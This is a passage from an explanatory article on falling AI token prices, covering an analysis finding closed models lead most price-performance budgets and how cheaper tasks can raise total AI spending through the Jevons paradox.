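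*Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), an analysis by Village, which sells data tools, identified the most capable model at each of 201 budgets per task, from 1% to three times what GPT-5 cost at high effort. In June, an open-weight model was the most capable at 41% of those budgets. By the end of October, that share had fallen to 3%, nearly all of it at the lowest budgets, where Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash still led. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 led at most of the other budgets.

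In Village's data, open models do well after a strong, cheap release, usually from DeepSeek, and then lose about half their share or more by the next quarter. Village suggests that closed companies can distil cheap models from their own best ones and may run them at lower cost because they serve so much traffic.

Village used the prices of hosted services, so its figures don't measure the cost of self-hosting directly. But a hosted price roughly reflects what a busy provider needs to charge, and a company using only half its machine's capacity will usually pay more. By Village's figures, then, self-hosted small models were seldom the cheapest choice in October, except for buyers with steady heavy use or hardware they already owned. The result depends on the range of budgets, since including much lower and much higher ones raises the open share to 16%. It also compares models by ownership,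 not size, and GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5, whose sizes are secret, may be small.

### Why total spending can rise while prices fall

If the price of a task falls to a tenth, the total bill falls only if people do fewer than ten times as many tasks. When a cheaper resource leads to more spending on it, economists call this the Jevons paradox. Martindale reports a 25-fold rise in the number of tokens people use. Even if every buyer had moved to a model at a sixth of the price, total spending would still have risen to about four times its earlier level.

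Lower token prices seem to be increasing AI use. According to Mills, the trading firm Citadel Securities told clients this was happening and that overall spending on AI was rising. DeepSeek's cheap V4.1 Flash reached first place on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, after its use there rose 172% in a week. In June, *How banks are looking to tame their growing AI bills* (Place, 2026) described banks looking for ways to use fewer tokens, partly because technology companies had changed how they charge for AI.

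Some of the growth is work that nobody would have paid for at the old price. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* describes a project to measure how often scientists reuse published brain data, which required a model to read about 10,000 papers. In March 2026 this would have cost several thousand dollars, so the company could afford only a sample. By August it cost a little over $100.

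In *Small Models Have Arrived*, the software developer French-Owen (2026) gives a similar example of a personalised daily news page that cost about $1 a day to produce with an earlier generation of models and about 10 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. Hardly anyone would buy it at $30 a month, but it could be a business at $3. French-Owen still uses the most expensive models for coding and expects demand for both kinds to grow.

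A company that does 1,000 tasks a month at $1 each pays $1,000. If the price falls to 10 cents, it pays $100 for the same tasks and saves $900. If it then finds uses for 30,000 tasks a month, its bill rises to $3,000, three times the original. The company is still better off, provided each extra task is worth at least 10 cents to it.

A lower price for the buyer doesn't always mean a saving for the whole economy. A smaller model that does the same task with less arithmetic frees chips and electricity for other work, but a seller who cuts prices by accepting a lower profit margin only transfers money to the buyer, without saving any resources. Part of the 2026 price war came from lower margins, since chip rents were rising while token prices fell. Chips freed by smaller models are put to other uses, so the world's total computing can keep growing even as each task needs less of it.

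A company can also save money by leaving other people with more work. If a bank replaces a large model with a small one that gives more wrong answers, the bank spends less, but its customers use their own time to correct the mistakes.
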